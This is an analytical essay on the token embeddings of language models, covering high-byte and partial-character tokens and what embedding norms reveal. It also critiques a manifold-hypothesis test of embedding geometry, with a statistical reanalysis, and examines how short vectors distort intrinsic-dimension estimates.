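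The characters that cause the splitting also vary with the kind of text. In Chinese, 82% to 86% of the cases are rare characters such as 冢 ("burial mound"). In code, the largest group (39%) is control characters, which usually result from reading a file in the wrong encoding. In one collection of conversations, a quarter of the cases are emoji.

The count covers only single-byte tokens, so it leaves out longer tokens that hold part of a character. These longer tokens must be common. If the tokenizer split every character missing from its vocabulary into single bytes, continuation bytes would make up at most three quarters of the high bytes, because a character has one first byte and at most three continuation bytes. With Qwen's tokenizer, their estimated share is 88%, so the first byte must often be part of a longer token. For example, the byte E0 begins every character in Devanagari and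 Thai, but it is one of the rarest high bytes as a token of its own.

Zhang and colleagues extrapolated from the sample to the training data by assuming six different mixtures of languages, code and other text. High bytes made up 0.15% to 0.27% of Qwen's tokens in five of the mixtures and 0.66% in the sixth, which had more text from rarely used languages. If Qwen3.8 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, as the earlier Qwen3 models were, a typical legal high byte occurred about 700 million times. The estimates for individual bytes range from fewer than 10 million to more than a billion.

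### Estimating frequency from vector length

In the second method, Zhang and colleagues used embedding norms, with the padding rows as a reference for tokens that never occur. In Qwen3.8-27B, 99% of these rows have input norms below 0.233, about a quarter of the median for ordinary tokens.

In all four models, the 13 high bytes that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 had norms far below those of trained tokens, and the other 115 did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, twelve of the 13 were within the range of the padding rows, and the thirteenth, FE, was just above it at 0.2332. In Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax, all 13 were within the range of the padding rows. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) likewise found F5 to FF among the rows with the smallest norms in GPT-OSS.

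The choice of reference rows matters in MiniCPM5. Its 13 impossible bytes have norms from 0.03 to 0.33, while the legal high bytes are all above 0.78, so the 13 are clearly a separate group. But the input rows of its reserved tokens are all zero, and compared with those, the impossible bytes would look trained. This difference between the impossible bytes and the reserved tokens suggests that the developers overwrote the reserved rows.

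All the legal high bytes had norms in the trained range, even F1, F2 and F3, which never occurred in the 540 MB sample. Unicode has assigned no characters to the ranges that begin with F1 and F2, so these bytes may have appeared in the training data as part of damaged text or software tests.

The norms can also give a rough estimate of how often a byte occurred. Zhang and colleagues first plotted the norms of ordinary tokens against their frequencies in the weighted sample. In Qwen3.8-27B, the median norm rises from 0.78 for very rare tokens to 1.11 for tokens that occur about once in 5,600, then falls slightly for the most common ones. To estimate each high byte's frequency, they then took the median frequency of all ordinary tokens with a norm within 0.01 of the byte's.

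A typical legal high byte in this model has a norm of 1.07. The median frequency estimated from the norms was 10⁻⁵·³⁰, or one in about 200,000 tokens, while the count from the sample gave 10⁻⁴·⁶⁹, or one in about 49,000. In 36 trillion tokens, these frequencies would mean 180 million and 730 million occurrences, respectively. The results for the other models were less consistent.

| Model | Estimate from norms: one in | Count from sample: one in | Norms too low by a factor of |
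|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 28,000 | 25,000 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 200,000 | 49,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,600,000 | 49,000 | 52 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 650,000 | 11,000 | 60 |

The method fails when the norm peaks and then falls as tokens become more frequent. In Qwen3.5-9B, the norm peaks at 0.96 for tokens that occur once in about 180,000 and drops to 0.79 for those that occur once in about 560. A norm just below the peak can therefore belong to a fairly rare token or a very common one. A vocabulary has many more rare tokens than common ones, so the median frequency of all tokens with a similar norm is too low. The high bytes in Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5 are on the falling side of the curve, and the more frequent ones tend to have smaller norms.

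Zhang and colleagues suggest that the most frequent tokens move towards the average vector and so become shorter, but they did not test this. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, yet their curves fold in different places, so the tokenizer can't be the cause.

The agreement for Qwen3.8-27B and MiniMax is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the frequencies used for the curve come from the same assumed mixture as the count, and an error in the mixture could affect both estimates. Even in Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate works only for the high bytes as a group. Among individual high bytes, the correlation between input norm and frequency is just 0.10. The output norm correlates better with frequency in this model (0.55), but hardly at all in MiniMax (0.06). A norm close to that of the padding rows is good evidence that a byte never occurred, but we can't infer much about a byte's frequency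 from a norm in the trained range.

### One row for many characters

A high byte can occur often in training without representing anything specific. A continuation byte holds only six binary digits of a character's code point, so it is the same for every character whose code point leaves the same remainder when divided by 64. For example, these four all end in A2:

| Character | What it is | Bytes |
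|---|---|---|
| 冢 | A rare Chinese character | E5 86 A2 |
| 😢 | A crying face | F0 9F 98 A2 |
| ቢ | The syllable "bi" in Amharic | E1 89 A2 |
| բ | The letter "b" in Armenian | D5 A2 |

When a tokenizer leaves A2 on its own in any of these characters, the model looks up the same input row, so training updates that row based on all of them. The row alone isn't enough to identify the character or even its script. The model has to infer both from the preceding bytes, much as it has to combine " n", "ort", "he" and "astern" to recognize "northeastern". Unrelated neighbours would be normal for such a token, and a long vector wouldn't mean that the model processes Amharic well.

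This is a particular problem for Amharic because nearly half of its tokens in Qwen3.8 are high bytes. The average Amharic token has only 1.9 bytes, while a single letter of the script takes three. Zhang and colleagues point out that the embeddings that represent Amharic were shaped mainly by other text, including rare Chinese characters and emoji.

The high-byte embeddings may represent something like "the second byte of an uncommon Chinese character". If so, the model would have rarely seen common characters as bytes, which could explain why Chinese needed more training after the conversion while ASCII text did not. Norms can't confirm this, because they don't show what a vector represents. Even with excellent byte embeddings, the later layers would have had to learn to assemble common characters from bytes, because those characters had always been whole tokens.

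Some of the characters involved are common. In Korean, 71% of the splits involve syllables without a token, and the examples Zhang and colleagues give include the everyday syllables 피, 타 and 플. 피 is the second half of 커피 ("coffee").

*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) proposes a different starting alphabet that would remove some of this ambiguity. Each character begins as two tokens, one for a block of characters from the same script and one for its position in the block. The first token would belong to a single script, unlike E0. But scripts would still share the position tokens, so the second token could be as ambiguous as A2. Land and Arnett have tested only how well this alphabet compresses text, not what embeddings a model would learn.

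### Tokens that cut characters apart

Byte-level BPE has to create some partial-character tokens because it joins two symbols at a time. To build a three-byte character such as 語, it must first join two of the bytes into a token. Other tokens combine a whole character with part of the next, which isn't needed to build either character.

*Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (Didenko, 2026) gives examples from GPT-OSS. One token consists of a space and the byte D0. About half of the lower-case Cyrillic letters begin with D0, so this pair occurs at the start of words with many different first letters. The pair is therefore more frequent than a space followed by any one letter, and BPE merges it early. Later merges add the second byte to produce " а", " б", " м" and so on. Another token, D0 BE D0, contains the whole letter "о" and the first byte of the next letter, and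 is the basis for "ов", "од" and "он".

Once the vocabulary includes these longer tokens, the intermediate ones have few uses left. Ordinary Cyrillic text can therefore contain no partial-character tokens even when the vocabulary has many. Land and Bartolo think this explains many of the under-trained partial-character tokens they found, just as it explains " TheNitrome". An extreme case among GPT-OSS's shortest rows is the five-byte token BE B3 E9 97 A8. These are the bytes of 澳门 ("Macau") without the first one, E6, so the token is probably left over from merges that built the full name. This is a simpler explanation than Finke's suggestion that the token mixes two text encodings.

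One such merge can lead to many others. Land and Arnett trained a Thai vocabulary of 64,000 entries using GPT-4o's rule for splitting text, and 42,831 of the entries mixed whole and partial characters. Many Thai characters begin with the bytes E0 B8, so early merges attached these two bytes to the end of the preceding character. Later merges then built on tokens that ended partway through a character.

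They also tried restricting merges to those that join bytes within one character or join complete characters. Across vocabularies for twelve languages, this reduced the average number of mixed tokens from 5,193 to 183. The restricted tokenizers also encoded the text in slightly fewer tokens, so the mixed tokens had not been making tokenization more efficient.

Land and Bartolo's check for unreachable tokens doesn't work for partial-character tokens, because it first decodes the token to text. Didenko avoids this by applying the merge rules directly to the token's bytes and checking whether they produce the same token. This shows whether the merge rules can build the token, but not whether the model learned anything about it.

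### What happens when two incomplete tokens meet?

A prompt can't contain a partial-character token on its own, but it can contain two that complete each other. Jang, Lee and colleagues used such pairs to test five models in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024). Partial-character tokens made up 0.9% to 1.2% of each model's vocabulary.

For example, Qwen2.5 has one token for the bytes E0 A4 and another for 9F E8 83 BD. Together they encode ट能, a Devanagari letter followed by a Chinese character. The second token contains the last byte of the Devanagari letter and all of the Chinese character. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5 what the text meant, it repeated the first character as an unreadable symbol and the second as 능, the Korean reading of 能.

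To test whether such pairs fail even when both tokens are well trained, they ranked each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's indicators, discarded the less trained half, and formed up to 100 pairs per model from the rest. Each pair combined different scripts, so it was unlikely to have occurred in training. They used four prompts to get the model to repeat each pair, for instance by asking what it meant or by including it in a list of usernames in a short program. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model couldn't repeat it in response to any of the four.

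For comparison, they replaced each token with a complete token of nearly the same rank. They also tested the original text with different tokens by splitting it between characters before tokenizing. The table shows the percentage of failures.

| Model | Incomplete pairs | Complete pairs | Same text, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 0 | 5 |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77 | 20 | 50 |
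| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 | 0 | 12 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| Command-R | 49 | 8 | 55 |

The complete pairs show that a low training rank can't explain most of the failures. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers matched the pairs by rank and not by script, so the resulting text may have been less unusual. The last column avoids this problem by keeping the text the same and changing only the tokens. This reduced the failures in four of the five models, even though the tokenizer would never normally produce the new sequences.

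Partial-character tokens aren't necessarily a problem. In the alternative version of ट能, the Devanagari letter is still split into two such tokens, E0 A4 and 9F, but this is a normal way for Qwen2.5 to read that letter. The original version is harder because a single token joins 9F to 能. The same four bytes end the common Chinese word 功能 ("function"), which is probably where the token comes from. If the model has seen this token almost only after the first two bytes of 功, it may have learned to read the token as the rest of that word and not as a separate 9F and 能.

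Jang and colleagues similarly argue that incomplete tokens can occur next to only a limited set of other tokens and depend heavily on those neighbours for their meaning, so an unfamiliar neighbour causes errors. The under-training account doesn't cover this kind of failure, because each token can be frequent even when the combination is new. Land and Bartolo's indicators can't detect it because they assess each token separately.

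Command-R does not fit this explanation, since it failed slightly more often with the alternative tokens. Of its 100 pairs, 81 combined Hebrew and Korean, so the researchers tested 38 such pairs in Llama 3.1. The alternative tokens reduced Llama's failures from 32 to 20, and the researchers concluded that the combination of languages was not the cause. But 20 out of 38 is 53%, about the same as Command-R's 55% and far above Llama's usual 5%. None of the Hebrew tokens in Llama were in the better-trained half of its vocabulary, so under-training may have caused some of these failures. Testing Command-R on pairs from other scripts would help to separate the effect of under-training from that of the language combination.

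## Which tokens did the manifold test flag, and are they unusual for their vocabulary?

Robinson and colleagues tested whether the region around each token has a regular shape, and flagged between 33 and 68 tokens in each of four models. They observe that these tokens often begin a word or are fragments of one, but that is true of most tokens in each of these vocabularies. The number of flagged tokens is also close to what chance alone would produce.

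### Manifolds and fibre bundles

A *manifold* is a shape that looks flat up close and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold, because a small patch of it looks like a flat sheet. A wire stuck into a block of wood isn't a manifold, because the wire has one dimension and the block has three. A shape made of pieces with different dimensions, like this one, is a *stratified space*.

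Many researchers assume the *manifold hypothesis*, which holds that data with many coordinates lie close to a manifold with far fewer dimensions. For GPT-2, it would mean that the embeddings, which are rows of 768 numbers, vary in far fewer than 768 directions, and that the count of directions is the same around every token.

Noise could hide such a shape, so Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser model, the *fibre bundle*. It has a base shape with the same kind of extra space, called the fibre, attached at every point. In a long strip of paper, the base is a line along the strip and the fibre is its width. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) picture a fibre bundle as a curved surface with some thickness, where the surface represents the information and the thickness the noise.

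### Counting neighbours

The test relies on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If tokens are evenly spread over an *n*-dimensional manifold, the number N(r) within a distance *r* of a given token is roughly K *r*ⁿ, where K depends on how densely they are packed. Taking logarithms gives

log N(r) ≈ log K + *n* log *r*

A plot of log N against log *r* is then a straight line whose slope is the local dimension. Curvature adds a term that grows with *r*², so the line is straight only at distances that are small compared with the manifold's radius of curvature.

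As an example, suppose tokens evenly fill a long strip two units wide, with 100 tokens per square unit. These are the counts for circles around a token in the middle of the strip:

| Radius | Tokens inside | Slope since the previous radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79 | |
| 1 | 314 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 765 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1,583 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3,192 | 1.0 |

The slope is 2 while the circle fits inside the strip. Larger circles stick out on both sides and gain tokens only along the strip's length, so the slope falls to 1.

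Robinson and colleagues prove that the slope of a fibre bundle can only fall as the radius grows. For a point on a wire attached to a block, the slope starts at 1 and rises when the growing ball reaches the block. They therefore test each token's curve for changes in slope. A statistically significant change in either direction counts against a manifold, and a significant increase also counts against a fibre bundle.

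Three symbols in GPT-2 illustrate this. The curve for "#" has no clear bend and a slope of about 53. The curve for "¢" becomes less steep at a distance of about 3.9, which fits a fibre bundle but not a manifold. The curve for "$" bends at 3.8 and again at 4.0, where its slope increases. None of these bends is significant at the level used for the paper's results, so the symbols aren't among the flagged tokens.

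The counts depend on density as well as dimension. If a token lies in a sparse region near a dense cluster, its curve steepens when the ball reaches the cluster, even if the dimension is the same throughout. With infinitely many tokens, shrinking the ball would avoid this, but a vocabulary has only tens of thousands. Embedding tables contain dense clusters, some of which form because rare tokens receive similar updates or because tokens share a script. The steepening could therefore come from training exposure, without any change in dimension.

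### What did the test find?

Robinson and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia 6.9B, Mistral 7B and Llemma 7B, a model for mathematics. They set the significance level at 0.001, so a perfectly regular neighbourhood should fail about one test in a thousand.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections (smaller + larger radius) | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
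|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 + 7 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 + 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 + 2 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 + 0 | 108 | 5 |

They present two kinds of evidence against a manifold: the list of tokens with significant bends and the wide variation in local dimension across the vocabulary. In GPT-2, for example, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531.

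The second kind of evidence depends heavily on the range of distances. Llemma's median estimated dimension is 4,096 at small radii, equal to the number of coordinates in each embedding, but 11 at larger radii. An earlier paper, *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis* (Dey, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), fitted a single line to each token's entire curve and got a median of 10.5 for Llemma's non-numeric tokens. It concluded that Llemma has far more coordinates than it needs and may overfit, but the later small-radius estimate would not support that.

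Curry and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied the method to about 4,500 images from a simple computer game. Using neighbours at distances of 40 to 60, they estimated dimensions from 6 to 45. When they used the 50th to 90th nearest neighbours instead, hardly any estimate was above 21.

Some of the variation in dimension follows recognizable groups of tokens. Dey and colleagues found a median dimension of 15.8 for GPT-2's 1,694 number tokens, compared with 498 for all its other tokens. On a poster about the later study, Robinson and colleagues label three groups in the distribution of dimensions. The first contains numbers, months, days and compass directions, the second contains single English words, and the third contains mostly word fragments.

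Dey and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is bad at mathematics because its number tokens lie so close together that the model treats them as interchangeable. Llemma has only 44 number tokens, which don't form a cluster. Of more than 160,000 mathematical questions, it answered five times as many correctly as GPT-2 did. However, Llemma is more than fifty times larger than GPT-2, and its developers trained it for mathematics. The tokenizer also determines how many number tokens a model has, so a model whose tokenizer splits most numbers into digits can't have a cluster of a thousand number tokens, whatever it learns about arithmetic.

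*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also finds low dimensions, using a different measure for each token, but concludes that embeddings do lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. Tokens with a low dimension often had neighbours with related meanings, while those with a high dimension did not. The disagreement is partly about what a manifold requires. Low estimates show that the tokens don't fill the whole space, but a single manifold would also need the same dimension everywhere.

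### Do the flagged tokens begin words unusually often?

Robinson and colleagues' lists of flagged tokens don't fully support their description of them. They write that GPT-2's flagged tokens can appear only at the beginning of words, that nearly all of Pythia's are fragments or short meaningless strings, and that Llemma's and Mistral's are a mixture of the two. But 23 of the 68 entries in GPT-2's list lack the label "Must start a word", among them "chemist", "uddled" and "ney". About 30 of Pythia's 54 entries are complete words or names, such as " psychotic", " Hebrew" and " chairman".

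Some of Pythia's entries also look meaningless only because of how the vocabulary file prints bytes. "áĢIJ" stands for the bytes E1 80 90 in GPT-2's convention, and those bytes encode the Burmese letter တ. Two similar entries are probably the Greek syllables πο and πε.

Even with an accurate count, we would need to know how common word-initial tokens are in the whole vocabulary to tell whether they are more likely to be irregular. If two thirds of all GPT-2 tokens were word-initial, a random selection of 68 would contain about 45 of them, which is the number in the list.

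Robinson and colleagues don't report these shares, so the table below is calculated from their lists. It shows how many entries have the label and the range of vocabulary shares consistent with a random selection (a 95% confidence interval).

| Model | Labelled "Must start a word" | Share of the list | Unremarkable if the vocabulary's share is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 45 of 68 | 66% | 54% to 76% |
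| Llemma 7B | 23 of 33 | 70% | 53% to 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 of 54 | 59% | 46% to 71% |

These ranges are wide because the lists are short. Each model's share plausibly falls within its range, since most words in English text follow a space and BPE builds its tokens from frequent strings. Counting the vocabulary entries that begin with Ġ or ▁ would give the exact share. But if GPT-2's share were 60%, for example, its list would still be too short to distinguish a slight preference for word-initial tokens from no preference.

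Llemma and Mistral can be compared more directly, because Robinson and colleagues describe their vocabularies as identical. If word-initial tokens made up between 53% and 60% of that vocabulary, neither model's list of flagged tokens would be unusual. But the lists differ rather a lot from each other, with word-initial tokens making up 70% of Llemma's and 45% of Mistral's. If the test picked tokens at random from the same vocabulary, a gap this large would occur only about 6% of the time. The gap might be due to luck, a real difference between the models, or vocabularies that are less alike than their equal size suggests. In any case, Mistral's low share is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for irregular tokens to begin words.

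The broader claim, that irregular tokens often either begin a word or are fragments, is even harder to test because almost any random selection of tokens would fit it. Nearly every token in an English vocabulary is one or the other, apart from punctuation, numbers and complete words without a leading space.

### Are Mistral's Korean, Chinese and byte tokens unusual?

Mistral's list of 40 tokens includes four Chinese tokens, one Korean token and one Cyrillic token, which together make up 15% of the list. By the same calculation as above, that share would be unremarkable if these three scripts accounted for anywhere from 7% to 29% of the vocabulary, or about 2,300 to 9,300 tokens.

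A fair comparison has to use the number of vocabulary entries in each script, not the amount of text in each language. Chinese uses thousands of characters, and each one with its own token takes up an entry, however rare it is. A vocabulary can therefore contain many Chinese tokens even if the training data contains little Chinese. The test weights every entry equally, so a script with many rare characters will appear often in the results even if its tokens are no more irregular than others.

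The list also includes the byte token 0xE3. In UTF-8, E3 is the first byte of the characters from U+3000 to U+3FFF, which include the Japanese hiragana and katakana. Mistral uses byte fallback, so this token occurs only when one of those characters has no token of its own. The 256 byte tokens make up 0.8% of the vocabulary, so a random selection of 40 tokens would include at least one of them 27% of the time.

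Another entry is the control character 06. If this is also a byte token, the list contains two byte tokens, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence that byte tokens are over-represented, because the lists contain so many kinds of token that one is likely to look over-represented by chance.

### How many rejections would chance produce?

At a significance level of 0.001, one token in a thousand should fail the test even if every neighbourhood is regular. That would be about 50 tokens each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each in Llemma and Mistral. In fact, 68 tokens failed in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia, 33 in Llemma and 40 in Mistral, or between 0.10% and 0.14% of each vocabulary.

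The comparison is fair only if the published p-values are uncorrected. A p-value is the probability of a bend at least as large as the observed one if the neighbourhood is regular. Researchers who run thousands of tests usually correct their p-values, for instance by multiplying each one by the number of tests. In the caption to their main results, Robinson and colleagues write that the smallest p-values account for multiple testing, but they don't name the correction there. Apart from rounding, these values match the smallest ones in the token lists, so Robinson and colleagues didn't correct the listed values any further for the number of tokens when summarising them. The values in the lists are either all corrected already or all uncorrected.

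If neighbourhoods are regular and the p-values are uncorrected, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so nine tenths of those below 0.001 should lie between 0.0001 and 0.001. The next table compares this prediction with the published lists. Like the other calculations here, the comparison does not come from Robinson and colleagues.

| Model | Between 0.0001 and 0.001: found | Expected by chance | Below 0.0001: found | Expected by chance |
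|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 57 | 45 | 11 | 5 |
| Llemma 7B | 18 | 29 | 15 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 29 | 10 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 42 | 45 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 147 | 148 | 48 | 16 |

The observed and expected totals for the larger p-values are almost identical. This is partly luck, because GPT-2 has more than expected and Llemma has fewer, but it would be a strange coincidence if the p-values had already been multiplied by 30,000 or 50,000 to correct for the number of tokens. Most likely, they are uncorrected and most of the 195 entries are due to chance.

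The test produced about three times as many very small p-values as expected, so it may have found some real irregularities. The p-values could also be too small. Each point on a token's curve includes all the neighbours counted at the previous points, so the points are not independent. A test that treats them as independent will overstate the significance of small bends.

The calculation assumes one test per token, which may also be wrong. In GPT-2's list, " laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice, with the same label but different p-values. Since a vocabulary has no duplicate entries, each token probably failed the test at two different radii. If so, the list contains 66 different tokens, and chance could produce up to twice as many rejections as the table shows.

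An independent run of the released code also gave results consistent with chance. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, ran the test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens and got three rejections, or two after removing the shortest vectors. The number expected by chance alone is four.

### Which tokens survive a correction?

The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false rejection in GPT-2 below 5%, a token's p-value has to be below 0.05 / 50,257, or about one in a million. If the published values are uncorrected, seven tokens pass:

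| Model | Highest p-value allowed | Tokens that pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | " Xan", "chemist" |
| Llemma 7B | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | "clojure", "agu", one Cyrillic token |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | " CV" |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | " psychotic" |

If each token had two tests, "agu" and the Cyrillic token would no longer be flagged. If the accepted risk were 0.1% instead of 5%, only "clojure", the name of a programming language, would still be flagged.

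A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is designed to keep false rejections to about 5% of the tokens that pass. Fifteen tokens pass, including "ember" and the Korean token in Mistral and "1990" and " tiene" (Spanish for "has") in Pythia. Only six of the 15 are word-initial, so the most convincing cases are not evidence that irregular tokens tend to begin words.

These tokens have no obvious feature in common. "chemist" and "clojure" lack a leading space and may be rarer than the same words with one, while " CV" is a common abbreviation. The tokens' frequencies in the training data and their nearest neighbours would be a better starting point for an explanation than their spelling.

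### What can a rejection mean?

Robinson and colleagues point out that a rejection shows only that a neighbourhood doesn't fit the assumed shape, not what shape it has. A neighbourhood that passes the test may still be irregular.

They also explain that their conclusions hold only at distances below the manifold's *reach*. The reach is the largest distance for which every point closer than that to the manifold has a single closest point on it. A circle with a radius of 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A tightly folded sheet has a small reach, and a ball with a radius larger than the reach can include tokens from the next fold. The token count then rises faster as the ball grows, even though the sheet has the same dimension everywhere.

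Researchers can't measure the reach accurately from a sample of points. Robinson and colleagues estimated a limit by inspecting the curves of randomly chosen tokens. If the true reach is smaller, some of the flagged tokens may lie on a strongly curved manifold. In their poster, they present the result as evidence against a manifold with *low* curvature. They need this qualification because a sufficiently curved manifold can pass through any finite set of points.

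Stratified spaces are the usual alternative to manifolds, but growth curves can hardly provide evidence against them. Curry and colleagues prove that almost any rising curve made of straight segments with whole-number slopes occurs at some point of some stratified space. Stratified spaces can therefore fit nearly any result, including bends that come only from uneven density.

Bernas and colleagues accept the finding but keep the weaker assumption that the tokens in every sufficiently small neighbourhood of related meanings lie close to some smooth manifold, whose dimension can differ between neighbourhoods. For more than 99.8% of the tokens, the test gives no reason to doubt this assumption, but for the reason above, that doesn't confirm it.

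### Do irregular tokens have several meanings?

Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from *polysemy*, or having several meanings. If the vectors for related nouns lie on one surface and those for related verbs on another, a word that is both a noun and a verb might lie where the surfaces meet. They cite 2020 work by Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius that linked irregular points in word embeddings to polysemy.

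Their examples are tokens for which the test rejected a fibre bundle. " affect", " monitor" and " wins" can each be a noun or a verb, and " wins" can also begin "winsome". "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. On the poster, they add "ly" in Mistral, which appears to connect a group of adverb endings with a group of other word pieces. That impression comes from a plot showing only three directions of a 4,096-dimensional embedding table.

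The statistical support for the examples is weak. The p-values for " affect", "aunder", " wins" and " monitor" range from 0.00008 to 0.0008, and none of the four is significant even after the milder correction. More importantly, Robinson and colleagues don't compare the flagged tokens with other tokens. Many English words can be both nouns and verbs, including "run", "watch" and "play", but none of these three is in the lists. The lists do include " Vladimir", " Isaiah" and " handwritten", which have few distinct meanings. And if a fragment counts as polysemous whenever some word containing it has two meanings, almost every fragment would qualify.

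If the meanings of English words caused the irregularities, the same words should also turn up in several models. Among the entries whose text Robinson and colleagues print, only " assumes" appears in more than one model's list, GPT-2's and Mistral's. Llemma and Mistral share none of these entries, even though their vocabularies are supposedly identical.

Robinson and colleagues interpret these differences as a fingerprint that training leaves on each model. Lists of false rejections would also differ from model to model, so the lack of overlap doesn't favor a fingerprint over chance. But it is evidence against polysemy as the main cause, because " affect" has the same meanings regardless of the model.

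Polysemy could still influence embeddings in ways that this test is too weak to detect. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that irregularities may come from the training process or from the language itself. Later writers have been less cautious. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) states as a finding that the irregular points correspond to words with multiple meanings and that models are unstable near them.

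### Would irregular tokens make a model's answers unstable?

Robinson and colleagues predict that a prompt containing a flagged token will produce less stable answers than a prompt with the same meaning but no flagged token. On the poster, they also suggest that irregular tokens might explain glitch tokens. This seems unlikely for most of their examples, which are ordinary words such as " playground" and " donor".

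The prediction rests on a theorem about whether a model's later layers can remove an irregularity. Suppose the context window has *w* tokens, each embedding has ℓ numbers, and all the tokens lie inside some manifold of dimension *d*. Now consider the first *m* tokens of the output. The theorem applies if

*m* > 2*wd* / ℓ  and  *m* ≤ *w*

Under these conditions, a *generic* transformer (any but an exceptional one) preserves the topology of the set of input sequences in its output. It can stretch and bend the set, but it can't merge two separate points or turn a junction into a smooth surface, so the irregularities remain.

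For Mistral, Robinson and colleagues use *d* = 48, the median dimension at small radii. With *w* and ℓ both 4,096, the first condition requires at least 97 output tokens. For GPT-2, *d* is 389, *w* is 1,024 and ℓ is 768. The theorem would need 1,038 output tokens, more than the context window holds, so it doesn't apply. It does apply with GPT-2's median dimension at larger radii, 14, which requires only 38 output tokens. Llemma likewise meets the conditions only with the larger-radius estimate.

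However, the theorem requires a manifold that contains all the tokens, and half of them have a local dimension at or above the median. A manifold can't contain a region with more dimensions than it has itself, so *d* should be at least as large as the highest reliable local dimension. The medians therefore don't show whether the conditions hold for any of the four models.

A model can also preserve an irregularity without producing unstable answers. Topology ignores distances, so the theorem doesn't limit how much an answer changes when the input changes slightly. A transformer is a continuous function of its input vectors wherever the tokens lie. If a smooth function bends a sheet of paper with a wire attached, the junction remains, but nearby points can stay close together.

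*Curved Inference* (2025) raises a related objection, that Robinson and colleagues examine only the embedding table and not the hidden states of later layers. According to the paper, the irregularities "may or may not persist during inference", and context may integrate some of these tokens smoothly while others cause abrupt changes. If the theorem's conditions hold, an irregularity cannot be removed completely, but only experiments with prompts could show whether what remains affects the answers. Those experiments would need to compare flagged tokens with unflagged ones of similar frequency, because rare tokens can cause unreliable answers whatever the shape of their neighbourhood.

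## How do short vectors distort measurements of the whole table?

A few dozen short vectors can more than double the estimated dimension of an embedding table. Quemy found strong distortions of this kind in eight of eleven models, and a related effect explains the very high local dimensions that Robinson and colleagues measured around GPT-2's tokens. Both effects occur because common methods use each token's nearest neighbours, and a short vector lies near the origin, close to almost every other vector in the table.

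### Estimating dimension from the nearest neighbours

Facco and colleagues introduced a method called TwoNN in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). It needs only two numbers for each token: the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest. Suppose the points around a token are evenly spread in *d* dimensions, at least as far as the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. A ball with a radius *m* times smaller has a volume *m*ᵈ times smaller, so

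P(r₂/r₁ > *m*) = 1/*m*ᵈ

As *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) points out, this depends only on the dimension and not on how densely the points are packed. In two dimensions, half of the ratios are above 1.41. In 20 dimensions, half are above 1.035, and in 300 dimensions, half are above 1.002. Ratios very close to 1 are therefore a sign of high dimension. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/*d*, which gives the estimate for a table of N tokens:

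*d* = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

The *k = 5 estimate* works the same way with five neighbours. The value for a single token is

4 / [ln(r₅/r₁) + ln(r₅/r₂) + ln(r₅/r₃) + ln(r₅/r₄)]

and the value for the table is the harmonic mean, which is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. The harmonic mean gives little weight to very high values. If half of the tokens have a dimension of 15 and the other half 1,000, it is only about 30.

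Both methods underestimate the dimension when it is high. In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) obtained an estimate of 130, with k = 5, for random vectors that fill all 300 dimensions. In Quemy's tests on artificial data, TwoNN gave 14 for a true dimension of 15 but only 45 for a true dimension of 80. The estimates are more useful for comparing tables than as literal counts of directions.

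### Why short vectors are close to everything

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart. A vector of length 0.1 that is perpendicular to both is only √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005 from each.

Related tokens point in more similar directions, but a vector near the origin is often still closer to each of them than they are to each other. Two vectors of length 1 are less than 1 apart only if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. Hamilton and Mimno found an average similarity of 0.369 between a word's forms with and without a leading space. At that similarity, two vectors of length 1 are 1.12 apart, while a vector near the origin is only about 1 from each.

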